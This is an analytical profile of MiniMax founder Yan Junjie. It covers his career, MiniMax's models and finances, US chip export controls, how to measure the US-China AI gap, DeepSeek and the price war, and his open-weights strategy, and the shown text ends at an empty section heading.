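# Yan Junjie on competing with US AI labs, chip shortages and DeepSeek

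## Who is Yan Junjie, and what does his company have at stake?

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born in 1989) is the founder, chairman and chief executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that trains large AI models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax is one of a small group of Chinese firms trying to catch up with the American frontier labs, which build the most capable models. It has far less money than they do and much poorer access to advanced chips. Since early 2025, Yan has given a handful of long interviews and speeches about how wide the gap is, whether good engineering can make up for scarce hardware, and what his Chinese rival DeepSeek changed.

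The hedge-fund founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab, in 2023. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. In mid-2026 it raised US$7.4 billion at a valuation of US$50 billion, and Liang put in two-fifths of the money himself, as the reporter Jing Yang explained in Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026).

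### From Baidu to MiniMax

Yan grew up in Henan province, where his father taught mathematics. At secondary school he was already teaching himself university-level maths and computer science. Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026) lists a mathematics degree from Southeast University in 2010, a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in 2015, and then a postdoctoral position at Tsinghua University.

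In 2014, before finishing his doctorate, he interned at the search company Baidu because he wanted enough GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) to find out how far deep learning could go. He recalls that at the peak he could use a third of Baidu's GPUs. According to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview from that autumn, he used them for image classification and object detection, and he and another intern came third in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, the leading contest in image recognition.

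Yan draws a lesson about scaling from Baidu, where researchers noticed that accuracy improved along a smooth, predictable curve as they added data and computing power. If that holds, a company can plan to improve its model by buying more hardware, without waiting for a new idea. OpenAI made the pattern famous in a 2020 paper, which showed errors falling as a power law, meaning that each doubling of resources cuts the error by about the same fraction. Yan told the entrepreneur and podcaster Luo Yonghao that people doing speech recognition had found it around 2014. "It happened at a Chinese company. But then... nothing," he said, in Turing Post's translation.

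Most of this checks out. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI* recounts that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked on speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014 and has said he saw the same thing there. Baidu researchers published a paper on predictable scaling in 2017, three years before OpenAI's. Yan's "we" seems to mean Baidu rather than himself, since by his own later account he was working on images, though Turing Post says he worked on speech. The speech group Amodei joined was in Baidu's California lab, so "a Chinese company" is accurate, but "China" is a bit of a stretch. Still, Baidu was free to buy GPUs in 2014 and had enough to lend a third of them to an intern, which weakens the idea that chips explain everything.

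Yan joined SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, in 2015. He rose to vice-president and ran the technical side of its smart-cities business, with more than 700 people under him. Two OpenAI systems drew him away from SenseTime, first the one that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, and then GPT-3. Yan plays Dota himself, and colleagues call him IO, after one of its characters. He also had a family reason. His grandfather wanted to write a memoir but could not type or easily organise his memories into prose, and the AI of the time, which mostly served businesses, was no help.

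Yan registered MiniMax in December 2021 with a few SenseTime colleagues. An early backer was miHoYo, the studio behind the game *Genshin Impact*. MiniMax's first app, Glow, let people chat with invented companions. The team expected it to be little more than an experiment, but it attracted several million users. After ChatGPT came out, Yan concluded that everything from data to infrastructure had to grow faster than he had planned.

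MiniMax has two main families of models. The M series handles language, and most of the effort on it goes into programming and agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The H series makes video, and also covers images and audio. Yan wants eventually to merge the two. He concedes that working on text, pictures and sound at once probably slowed the company down at first. The newest language model, M4, came out on 3 December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and uses 66 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

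### Compute, inference and the chip rules

Yan's argument about competing with richer labs uses a few technical terms. *Compute* means the chips and processing time needed to train and run a model. *Inference* is running a trained model to get an answer, and the inference cost is the cost of the computing this requires. *Post-training* comes after the model's first large pass over data. During this stage, the model tries tasks, gets feedback and adjusts.

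Those tries are themselves inference, and Yan relies heavily on this link. If a lab that can afford a million practice attempts halves the cost of each one, it can run two million on the same budget, and the model should be better as well as cheaper to run. He explains the company's name the same way, with "Mini" standing for the cost of inference and "Max" for intelligence. He has said that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system anywhere.

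A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes its learned numbers so that others can run it on their own machines and adapt it. The developer may still keep the training data and much of the code private. MiniMax charges customers to use its models over the internet, but it also publishes the weights of many of its models for free. One reason Yan gives is that outsiders will try things his staff have no time for. His example is the American company fal.ai, which did its own post-training on MiniMax's H3 video model and got a version that produces five seconds of video in three seconds. He says MiniMax will keep publishing weights until it reaches artificial general intelligence, or AGI. His test for AGI is that new scientific theories and breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI".

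*Export controls* are the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. They have changed often:

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it mostly refused, for sales to China of the best AI chips and of advanced chip-making equipment.
- **October 2023.** It extended the limits to the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to slip under the first ones.
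- **January to May 2025.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips country by country around the world. The Trump administration dropped it before it applied.
- **April to December 2025.** Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and let them resume in July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers.
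- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department turned to chips in data centres outside China, with a rule that it announced on 16 November and that took effect three days later.

The last step matters a good deal for a company like MiniMax. Chinese firms that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor had still been able to rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The new rule is meant to stop companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, including China, from training models that way. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

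MiniMax has probably used chips of this class. According to an item in 鉅亨網's *#MiniMax 新聞*, three days before the announcement Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that the open weights of six models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers carry traces matching Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Such traces cannot show whether a company owned or rented the chips.

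### What he stands to gain or lose

MiniMax listed on 9 January 2026 and raised HK$4.8 billion (US$619 million), according to TMTPost's *Baillie Gifford, Singapore’s GIC Join MiniMax’s $619 Million Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at HK$345, up 109%, and later reached about HK$1,330 (roughly US$170) before falling for months. In late August they stood at HK$314. On 20 October, a day after MiniMax released a cheaper language model, they touched HK$168.3, at that point their lowest price since the listing, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). By 8 November they were at HK$156 and the company was worth HK$54.9 billion, according to 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*.

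That is 88% below the peak and slightly less than the first investors had paid. The price may have gone lower still, because the shares dropped another 13% in morning trading on 16 November. M4's release on 3 December then lifted the shares, at least briefly, and the next day they rose by as much as 48%.

In early July, a six-month ban on sales by MiniMax's early shareholders ended, and the stock fell nearly 18% in one day and another 12% the next morning. On that second day, 10 July, Yan wrote to staff that until AGI arrived "I will no longer accept any salary from the company". Shen (2026), who saw the memo, reported in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak* that the company was trying to raise US$2 billion at the time.

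The salary is worth less than the shares Yan also promised, which amount to 4% of the company for long-serving staff and another 1% for a fund for open-source developers. At the market value of about HK$100 billion that the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網 gave two days earlier, those shares were worth about HK$5 billion. Someone who can give away that much stock has a lot to gain or lose from the share price. It is also unclear when his pay would start again, because Shen explains AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every field, which is a different standard from Yan's own test about scientific discovery.

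Yan also has a stake in his standing with the government. On 19 January, ten days after the listing, he spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on the government's annual work report and the next five-year plan. He was the second founder of a Chinese foundation-model company to take part in such a symposium, after DeepSeek's Liang, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. The official account does not separate the speakers' remarks, so what Yan told the premier is not on record. MiniMax then earned more than 70% of its revenue outside China, so he has reason to avoid offending either Beijing or his customers abroad. That probably limits how bluntly he will talk about chip policy.

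These interests give him reasons to say different things. A chief executive raising money wants investors to believe that the gap with America can close. But when a model disappoints, the most comfortable explanation is a shortage of compute. To his credit, Yan does not always use it. On 6 December 2026 he blamed the weak showing of M3, the previous flagship, on MiniMax's own organisation, saying that only one department had been working on large models. Yicai's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026) relayed his remarks from another Chinese outlet.

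### Where his statements come from

Four long statements, plus the December event, carry most of what Yan has said on these subjects.

| Date | Setting | Language |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost, largely about open source | Chinese |
| July 2025 | Keynote, "Everyone's AI", at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Chinese |
| December 2025 | Long conversation with Luo Yonghao for Luo's podcast | Chinese |
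| Autumn 2026 | Interview with Lawrence Burns for the podcast *Invest in Progress* | English |
| 6 December 2026 | MiniMax's open day in Shanghai | Chinese |

The autumn podcast is the only one of these in English, and its host is not neutral. Scottish Mortgage, the British investment trust that makes *Invest in Progress*, bought into MiniMax at the January listing. If it paid the offer price, its original stake had returned to about its starting value by early November, when the Chinese press picked up the interview. The trust also owns part of Anthropic, an American competitor. Burns, who manages investments there, visited Yan in December 2025 and afterward estimated that the best Chinese models reach about 95% of American performance. He already agreed with Yan before the interview. He argues in his own writing that restricted access to chips has pushed Chinese labs to do more with less,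 and on the podcast he asked Yan whether plentiful compute had spoiled the American ones.

Chinese outlets translated the podcast into Chinese, so an English quotation taken from their articles is a translation of a translation and will not match what Yan said. The short phrases on Scottish Mortgage's own page, such as the one about breakthroughs that "mostly depend on AI", are safer to quote. The Chinese interviews mostly reach English readers as excerpts. Turing Post, for instance, prints Yan's remark that he "would have made it open source on day one" without a date or context, though it comes from the January 2025 interview. One of the fuller English summaries of the Shanghai keynote is on a personal blog, huneesoinsane, and its wording should not be treated as his exact words. Tech Buzz China reports that MiniMax has 2.36 billion users, while Geopolitechs reports 212 million. Somebody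 probably misplaced a decimal point, because Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million.

Reporters at the December open day also differed on why Yan gave M4 a mark of 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, for the state-run Global Times, reported that the reason was limited computing power, the biggest constraint in building M4. Yicai reported that it was because M4 was only a small starting point, and Yan may well have given both reasons.

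In an interview with 环球时报, the Chinese-language sister paper of the Global Times, Yan said he did not see computing power or data as the bottleneck, since new methods could get around both. The interview probably dates from around the end of 2025, because he described the company as four years old with nearly 400 staff. About a year later, however, computing power was the biggest constraint.

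## How far behind the US labs does he say China is?

Yan has given two figures for the gap, one in 2024 and one in 2025, and they probably don't measure the same thing. Yan didn't give a new figure when Burns asked for an update in autumn 2026.

### From error rates to "50 points"

Yan first put a number on the gap in July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said Chinese models that were trying to catch up with ChatGPT had error rates of around 60–70%, against 30–40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. He named no test in the remarks reported by Sun (2024) in *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax*. At the midpoints of those ranges, 65% and 35%, the Chinese models made nearly twice as many errors as GPT-4. GPT-4 was already sixteen months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released better models in the previous two months, so the gap with the best US models was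 probably larger.

Yan wanted to cut error rates to single digits within six months to a year, which he thought would let models properly help people with their work. That deadline passed by July 2025, but he didn't name a test, so nobody can check whether he met it.

In June 2025, MiniMax said its new M1 model equalled the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Sternlicht (2025) reported in Fortune. Yan's own estimate six months later was less optimistic.

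The well-known estimate is that the best Chinese models reach about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. It dates from Burns's visit in December 2025. Burns has presented the 95% figure as his own view, but 字母榜 writes that Burns heard it from Yan during the visit, and 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax* also credits Yan. The figure is probably Yan's, but it comes from a private meeting and his exact words are not on record.

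Burns raised the numbers again on the podcast, which came out on 3 November 2026. Yan said that the last 5% would take time and, in 字母榜's version, that it might be harder than the first 95%. 钛媒体's version leaves out the "might". Yan also said that both countries were still at an early stage on the way to AGI. He cared more about how fast models were improving, and thought Chinese and American ones had improved at about the same pace for three years. When they recorded the interview, he was still working on a model called M3 Pro, from which he expected an important breakthrough. It may be the model that MiniMax released a month later as M4.

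On 6 December, three days after that release, Yan said M4 was probably the best model in China, but that inside the company "it may only have got to 50 points". The quotation is translated from the Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026). Chinese schools usually mark out of 100 with a pass mark of 60, so his audience would have understood 50 as a fail. The number looks like a rough mark against what MiniMax hopes to build. There is no sign that it came from a test, a marking scheme or a comparison with American models, so it can't be compared with the 95%.

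One reason for the low mark was that Yan thought MiniMax had not done nearly enough reinforcement learning, the trial-and-feedback part of post-training. Chen (2026) reports in *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, an article for the Securities Times, that Yan said it used only 20% of the company's total compute and that the next version would raise this to 50%. The Paper (2026), the Shanghai news site whose account Yicai relayed, instead describes the 20% as a share of the compute used for M4's first large training pass, which would make it about a sixth of the two stages combined. The Paper is probably right, because 凤凰网科技 reports that MiniMax used the same comparison in its own description of M4.

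At the same event, Yan addressed why Chinese models had not improved fast enough, a question people outside the company had been asking. He said the underlying models were too small and the reinforcement learning could have been better. A month earlier, he had said on a British podcast that the two sides were improving at the same pace.

The remark about equal pace is also hard to reconcile with his numbers. If Chinese models went from about half of GPT-4's success rate to 95% of the frontier in seventeen months, they must have been improving faster than the American ones. At an equal pace, China should be about as far behind as it was three years ago. Whether both claims can be true depends on what the 95% is a percentage of.

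### What could "95%" measure?

Performance has no natural unit, but the simplest measure is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. If the best American model answers 95 in 100 correctly, a Chinese model with 95% of that performance answers about 90. The Chinese model then makes nearly 10 mistakes to the American model's 5, or almost twice as many. In Yan's 2024 figures, Chinese models also made almost twice as many mistakes as GPT-4. On this measure, China went from about half of American performance to 95% of it, while the ratio of mistakes, which is what matters to someone who has to find and fix them, hardly changed.

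A test with a maximum score can also make a steady lag look like a shrinking one. Suppose American models score 40, 80, 95 and 99 at six-month intervals, and Chinese models get the same scores six months later. When the Americans reach 80, the Chinese are at 40, or 50% of American performance. Six months later they are at 84%, and six months after that at 96%, though they have been six months behind the whole time. This is probably the most charitable way to reconcile Yan's statements, and it also explains why the last few points would be the hardest, since models tend to solve the easy questions first.

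The best-known percentage from an outside body is the 2.7% gap in Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, which has a different problem. The index compares the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own question. In March 2026 the American leader had 1503 points and the Chinese leader 1464, according to 汤. Stanford's percentage is that 39-point lead divided by the Chinese score.

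Arena's points work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores means anything. The chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the difference in points. For 39 points this gives 0.556, so people prefer the American model about 56% of the time (counting a tie as half a win). The starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding or subtracting 1,000 points from every model would not change a single prediction, but it would change the percentage gap a good deal:

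| Scale | US leader | Chinese leader | Gap as a percentage | US model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1503 | 1464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 1,000 points subtracted | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 1,000 points added | 2503 | 2464 | 1.6% | 56% |

If Yan's 95% were a ratio of Arena scores, the top Chinese model would have been about 75 points behind the top American one, and voters would have preferred the American model about 61% of the time. The same calculation for March 2026 gives 97%. There is no evidence that he calculated it this way, and he may have just meant "nearly as good".

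Even the 56% can mislead, because it averages over whatever people happen to ask. Many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on style or luck. Suppose the two models are equally good on eight questions out of nine and the American one is always better on the ninth. Voters would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time. A 39-point lead matters a lot if that ninth question is the hard one a company would pay to have answered.

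Long tasks further widen the gap between models that differ only slightly. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time, about a third as often. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect of errors, but MiniMax now advertises its models for long tasks. In its main demonstration of M4, the model worked for 24 hours and made more than 4,000 calls to software tools to build a web browser from an empty folder.

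### The lag in months

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of this trouble. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score, so shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change it. The choice of test still affects it, and a month's lag means a larger difference in capability when the best models are improving quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, measured the gap in January 2026 with an index that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

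Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, gave similar figures after touring Chinese labs in April 2026. An introduction to his interview in 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) puts the American lead at about five to six months overall, and at six to nine months on standard tests. He thought the lead was larger in everyday use than on the tests. He also expected the generally accepted gap to grow to between six months and a year over the following twelve months. In September, Lambert (2026) discussed the question again with JS Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, and was struck by how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

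In early December 2026 the strongest publicly released models are all American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best Chinese models are some months behind. It is too early to say exactly where M4 ranks. Yan claimed first place only within China, although 凤凰网科技 wrote that MiniMax was back at the global frontier. The article's direct comparison is between the speed of M4 and that of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1. It adds that outside evaluations have yet to show how good M4 is.

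Yan did mention one American model when explaining why M4 had to be so large. He said that the world's strongest model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, and that it had begun to make problems in drug development and robotics solvable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Yan dated the start of M4's design to 2025, so he has either the model or the date slightly wrong. If M4 can now do what Opus 4.6 could do at its release, MiniMax is about ten months behind, or less if M4 is better.

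These comparisons all use publicly available models. The leading American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead is probably longer than their lead in public models. Chinese labs have stronger unreleased models too, but seem to hold them back for less time. M4 finished its first training pass about two months before its release, and MiniMax spent the time between on reinforcement learning. Lambert also noted that Chinese labs release their models faster.

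### Has the gap narrowed?

There is a strong case that the gap has narrowed, if the starting point is early enough. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China has gone from up to five years behind to just a few months. Five years looks too high. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and a group at Tsinghua University released a model of roughly similar size and ability in August 2022, which suggests a lag of about two years. The start-up Zhipu built that model with Tsinghua, which also undercuts Yan's recollection, as reported by 钛媒体, that MiniMax was the only Chinese company working on large language models before ChatGPT. The gap has still shrunk a lot, from about two years to about seven months.

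According to 汤, American and Chinese models have swapped the lead on Arena several times since the start of 2025, which could not happen if China were always half a year behind on everything. Lambert thinks the United States lost the lead in open models in the summer of 2025, and a year later he rated Moonshot's and Zhipu's as the best in the world. He didn't name MiniMax's, so Yan may not have been describing his own models when he said the best Chinese ones were at 95%.

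Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, is more doubtful. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he said that the excitement over Chinese open models was misleading. He said the gap had not narrowed as people imagined and might even be widening, because the Americans keep most of their best models closed. His remark deserves some weight because Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong only days before, which gave him a strong incentive to tell investors that it was catching up. But he also wanted more money and chips for Chinese research, which gave him a reason to stress the gap.

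Epoch's figures fit Tang's first claim better than his second. They show a lag that has risen and fallen since 2023 without clearly closing, but they can't show whether it is widening inside the labs, where his argument applies. Chinese models may also score close to American ones on public tests partly because Chinese labs train on the output of American models. Measured in months, Chinese models seem to have done most of their catching up before 2024, and they have since roughly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. Yan made much the same point to Burns about speed, which is a more modest claim than the 95% figure.

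## What did DeepSeek and the price wars change for him?

While Chinese labs were trying to keep up with American ones, they were also undercutting each other. The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek released its V2 model and charged as little as 1 yuan (US$0.14) per million tokens, a small fraction of OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek responded quickly, according to KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025). DW (2025) reported that Alibaba's cloud division cut some prices by as much as 97%.

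Liang told a Chinese outlet that July that DeepSeek did not care about the price war and was concentrating on AGI. DeepSeek could take that position because his hedge fund financed it. The big technology companies could subsidize cheap tokens with profits from their other businesses. MiniMax had neither source of funding.

But MiniMax was less exposed to the price war than it might have been. The war was mostly over what developers and companies pay to use a model over the internet, and MiniMax then earned most of its money from consumer apps. It has since moved into the part of the market where price competition is fiercest. Business customers brought in 30.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 63.4% a year later, according to 钛媒体.

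### January 2025

DeepSeek released its next big model, V3, in December 2024. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that China's AI community had rarely mentioned the company before then. That is hard to reconcile with a price war that had already drawn in half the industry, but V3 and R1 did get researchers asking who DeepSeek was.

MiniMax first published the weights of its own models on 15 January 2025. The release, called MiniMax-01, included one model for text and one that also handles images (MiniMax, 2025). The text model had 456 billion parameters and came with a 68-page technical paper. DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January, the day the World Economic Forum opened its annual meeting, as Huanqiu's *锚定AI普惠“新坐标* (2025) mentions. R1 can't explain MiniMax's decision, because MiniMax released its weights five days earlier.

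Yan told LatePost in an interview that month that he would have gone open source "on day one". He put the delay down to being a first-time founder who "lacked a lot of experience", in Turing Post's translation. The interview's exact date is less certain than the release's. KrASIA quoted the remark as recent in a January article that also covers a speech model MiniMax launched on the 20th, and the DeepSeek model it discusses is V3. So the remark, like the release, probably came before R1, or at the latest within days of it. Either way, MiniMax had already gone open source when he made it.

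DeepSeek's earlier models could still have influenced him. V2 was open as well as cheap, and V3 came out only weeks before MiniMax-01. Turing Post describes MiniMax as changing its mind gradually, starting in 2024, so V2 may have played a part. R1 has since overshadowed these earlier releases. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), published by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, starts its history of Chinese open-source AI with the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025. MiniMax had posted its announcement on the same website the week before.

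R1 probably changed what Yan's competitors did more than it changed his own thinking. In the following months Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent put more effort into their own models, and many smaller companies cut back their ambitions, according to The Wire China. MiniMax kept training and publishing large models.

### Users, advertising and reputation

The reasons Yan gave in the January interview had more to do with how Chinese companies were spending their money than with DeepSeek. He said the industry had fallen for the "massive misconception" that a model improves faster when more people use it. Phone apps often work that way. A video app with more viewers collects more data on what people like, which helps it attract more viewers. Chinese AI companies had copied this approach and were paying to attract users. According to KrASIA, the ten biggest AI apps had run more than 6.25 million advertisements,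 costing around 1.5 billion yuan (US$210 million). That is about seven times MiniMax's 2024 revenue.

If better models come from research, most of that money is wasted. Yan thought a company should build what he called a technology brand, a reputation for good research, and he admitted that MiniMax had underestimated how much this mattered. Publishing weights helps because outsiders can test the model. He also argued that models from different companies become alike much faster than the communities around them do, and that any company not clearly in first place has little choice but to open its models. He compared this to phones, where Apple can keep its system closed because it controls the relationship with the customer, while other manufacturers rely on Android.

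The comparison with Android is only partly reassuring. Google gives Android away and earns its money from search and its app store, but MiniMax increasingly earns its money by selling access to the same models it gives away.

Yan has not been entirely consistent about users, either. Turing Post also quotes him, without a date, as saying that consumer apps produce the "diverse, messy, creative data" that general intelligence needs. The two views are compatible if variety matters more than volume, because a lab would then learn much less from its next twenty million users than from its first million. It counts in his favour that he played down the value of users when MiniMax's companion app Talkie reportedly had nearly 30 million a month.

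Yan has said little about DeepSeek itself, at least in the interviews that other outlets have quoted or translated, so any claim that it changed his strategy is an inference from the dates. The passages that KrASIA and Turing Post take from his January and December 2025 interviews contain no opinion of it. In late January 2026, 环球时报 recalled how DeepSeek had stunned the world and asked him what Chinese companies would do next. Yan talked about coding, agents and MiniMax's video models, and didn't mention DeepSeek. In answer to another question, he said that open source had brought Chinese AI the world's attention and trust, which is about as close as he came to giving DeepSeek credit.

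### The forecast of July 2025

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yan said the inference cost of leading models had fallen tenfold in a year and could fall tenfold again in the next year or two. This wording comes from MiniMax's own English transcript (MiniMax, 2025).

TechNode (2025), which reported the forecast, illustrated the price war with custom AI projects that had sold for more than 10 million yuan in 2023 and were later offered for as little as 200,000. The example is TechNode's, not Yan's, and it compares expensive projects from one year with the cheapest from another. MiniMax had little to lose from falling prices because Yan had decided early on not to rely on custom work.

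A customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. In the same speech, Yan said that a chatbot conversation had used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while a single session with an agent could now use millions. If usage rises 400-fold, from 5,000 tokens to 2 million, and the price per token falls tenfold, the customer pays 40 times as much for the session. Yan can therefore predict both falling prices and growing sales, provided the agent does work that is worth the money.

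His forecast runs until July 2027, and the evidence from MiniMax's own models is mixed so far. The company says that M3.1 Flash, the cheaper language model it released in October 2026, cut the total cost of an agent's task by 70% compared with the previous generation. Two such cuts in a row would make a task eleven times cheaper. But M2, the language model MiniMax was selling at the start of 2026, used 10 billion parameters for each token, and the current flagship, M4, uses 66 billion, so it probably needs more than six times as much computing per token. Better chips and software can make up some of the difference. He predicted a tenfold fall for "leading models", which is harder to believe than the same fall for a fixed level of ability, where a small new model can replace a large old one.

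### Profit from lower costs

On *Invest in Progress*, Burns pointed out that MiniMax was losing money and asked how it would become profitable. According to 汤, Yan answered that AI companies make a profit by continually lowering the cost of inference, not by raising prices. In 钛媒体's version, he called this a moat for both revenue growth and future profit.

Whether it is a moat depends on what competitors do. Suppose MiniMax charges $1 for a batch of tokens that costs it 80 cents to produce. If it halves the cost and keeps the price, its profit triples from 20 cents to 60. But DeepSeek and others are cutting their costs too, and if competition pushes the price down to 50 cents, MiniMax makes only 10 cents a batch and has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the original 20 cents. So lower costs bring lasting profit only if MiniMax cuts them faster than its rivals do, or if sales grow quickly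 enough to make up for thinner margins. The price war suggests that customers get much of the savings.

At a government briefing on 28 May 2026, China Daily asked Yan when MiniMax would make a profit. He gave no date, saying that the industry's main issue was "still how to accelerate development" and that Chinese AI would make a major leap that year. The next day MiniMax signed an agreement to prepare for a second stock market listing, in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. A second listing would give it more money to cover its losses.

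Those losses are large, though revenue has grown fast. MiniMax took in 24 million yuan in 2023, 208 million in 2024 and 539 million (about US$79 million) in 2025. Its official loss for 2025 was 12.76 billion yuan, but most of that came from changes in the recorded value of its financial liabilities. For a start-up, these typically include special shares held by early investors. When the company's value rises, it records a bigger debt to them, which counts as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Without this effect, MiniMax lost 1.92 billion yuan, about 3.6 yuan for every yuan of revenue.

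In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of US$116.6 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted loss of US$293 million. It lost about US$2.50 for every dollar of revenue, which is an improvement. But it lost about as much in those six months as in all of 2025, when its adjusted loss was roughly US$280 million at the exchange rate implied by its revenue figures.

Yan also told Burns that annualised revenue had passed US$800 million in August, with more than 80% of it from business customers. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so MiniMax took in about US$67 million that month:

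| Revenue | Monthly average, January–June 2026 | August 2026, implied |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | $12.3 million | about $53 million |
| Consumer apps | $7.1 million | about $13 million |
| Total | $19.4 million | about $67 million |

June revenue was probably well above the half-year average, but the jump is still very large. If revenue stayed at August's level from July to December, it would total US$400 million, so the full-year results will be a good check on his figure.

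MiniMax's first-half revenue and loss add up to spending of about US$68 million a month, almost exactly the revenue it seems to have had in August. It would have roughly broken even that month if its costs had stayed the same, but they can't have, because several times as much paid use takes more computing, and MiniMax was probably training M4 at the time. How close it is to a profit depends mainly on how much of each dollar of revenue is left after paying for inference, and Yan is betting on that margin.

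### Do free weights help sales?

Yan told Burns that publishing weights is a catalyst for making money, not an alternative to it. To show the interest it creates, he said outside developers had built about 300 models on H3 within two weeks of its release. Yan also cited open weights when Burns asked how MiniMax could compete with much richer companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance keeps its rival video model, Seedance, closed. 钛媒体 adds that companies and government bodies tend to prefer open models because they can run them on their own machines and keep their data there.

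But a customer who does that doesn't need to buy tokens from MiniMax. A cloud company can also take published weights and, where the licence allows it, sell access to the same model. It pays for inference but not training, so it can charge less than MiniMax and still make money. Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* makes a related argument about DeepSeek, that a strong open model at a low price forces everyone else to charge less, give more away, or both. The profile has little detail, and it calls R1 recent while quoting the price of a MiniMax model from a year later, but its argument is sound. MiniMax also puts the same pressure on others.

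MiniMax still keeps its training systems and large-scale deployment software private, which should help it run its models more cheaply than other hosts can. H3 itself is only partly open. The licence limits where people can use it, and a company whose commercial product uses H3 and brings in more than US$20 million a year needs MiniMax's written permission. One component, which interprets complicated requests that mix different media, is available only as a service on MiniMax's own machines. Small developers can therefore experiment for free, but they have to negotiate with MiniMax if they succeed. This arrangement suits Yan's idea of a catalyst better than complete openness would.

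The sales figures are consistent with his claim but don't prove it. Revenue from business customers rose eightfold, from about US$9 million in the first half of 2025 to US$73.9 million in the first half of 2026, while MiniMax was publishing weights. The company attributes the growth to more use of its paid service, more paying users and the success of a subscription plan for tokens. Good models at low prices might have sold just as well with closed weights. A better test would compare how many tokens people buy from MiniMax with how many they get from other companies running the same models.

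Yan's promise to keep publishing weights until AGI goes further than his original reasoning, which was that only companies outside first place have to open up. By that reasoning, a company that reached first place could stop, but the promise makes no such exception. It would be hard to hold him to it, because nobody will be able to say exactly when his test for AGI was met. Keeping the promise also depends on the Chinese government. On 23 October 2026, MiniMax announced that it had registered technology exports with China's Commerce Ministry, covering the open release and foreign licensing of some of its recent and future models.

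## Can Chinese labs reach the frontier with fewer chips?

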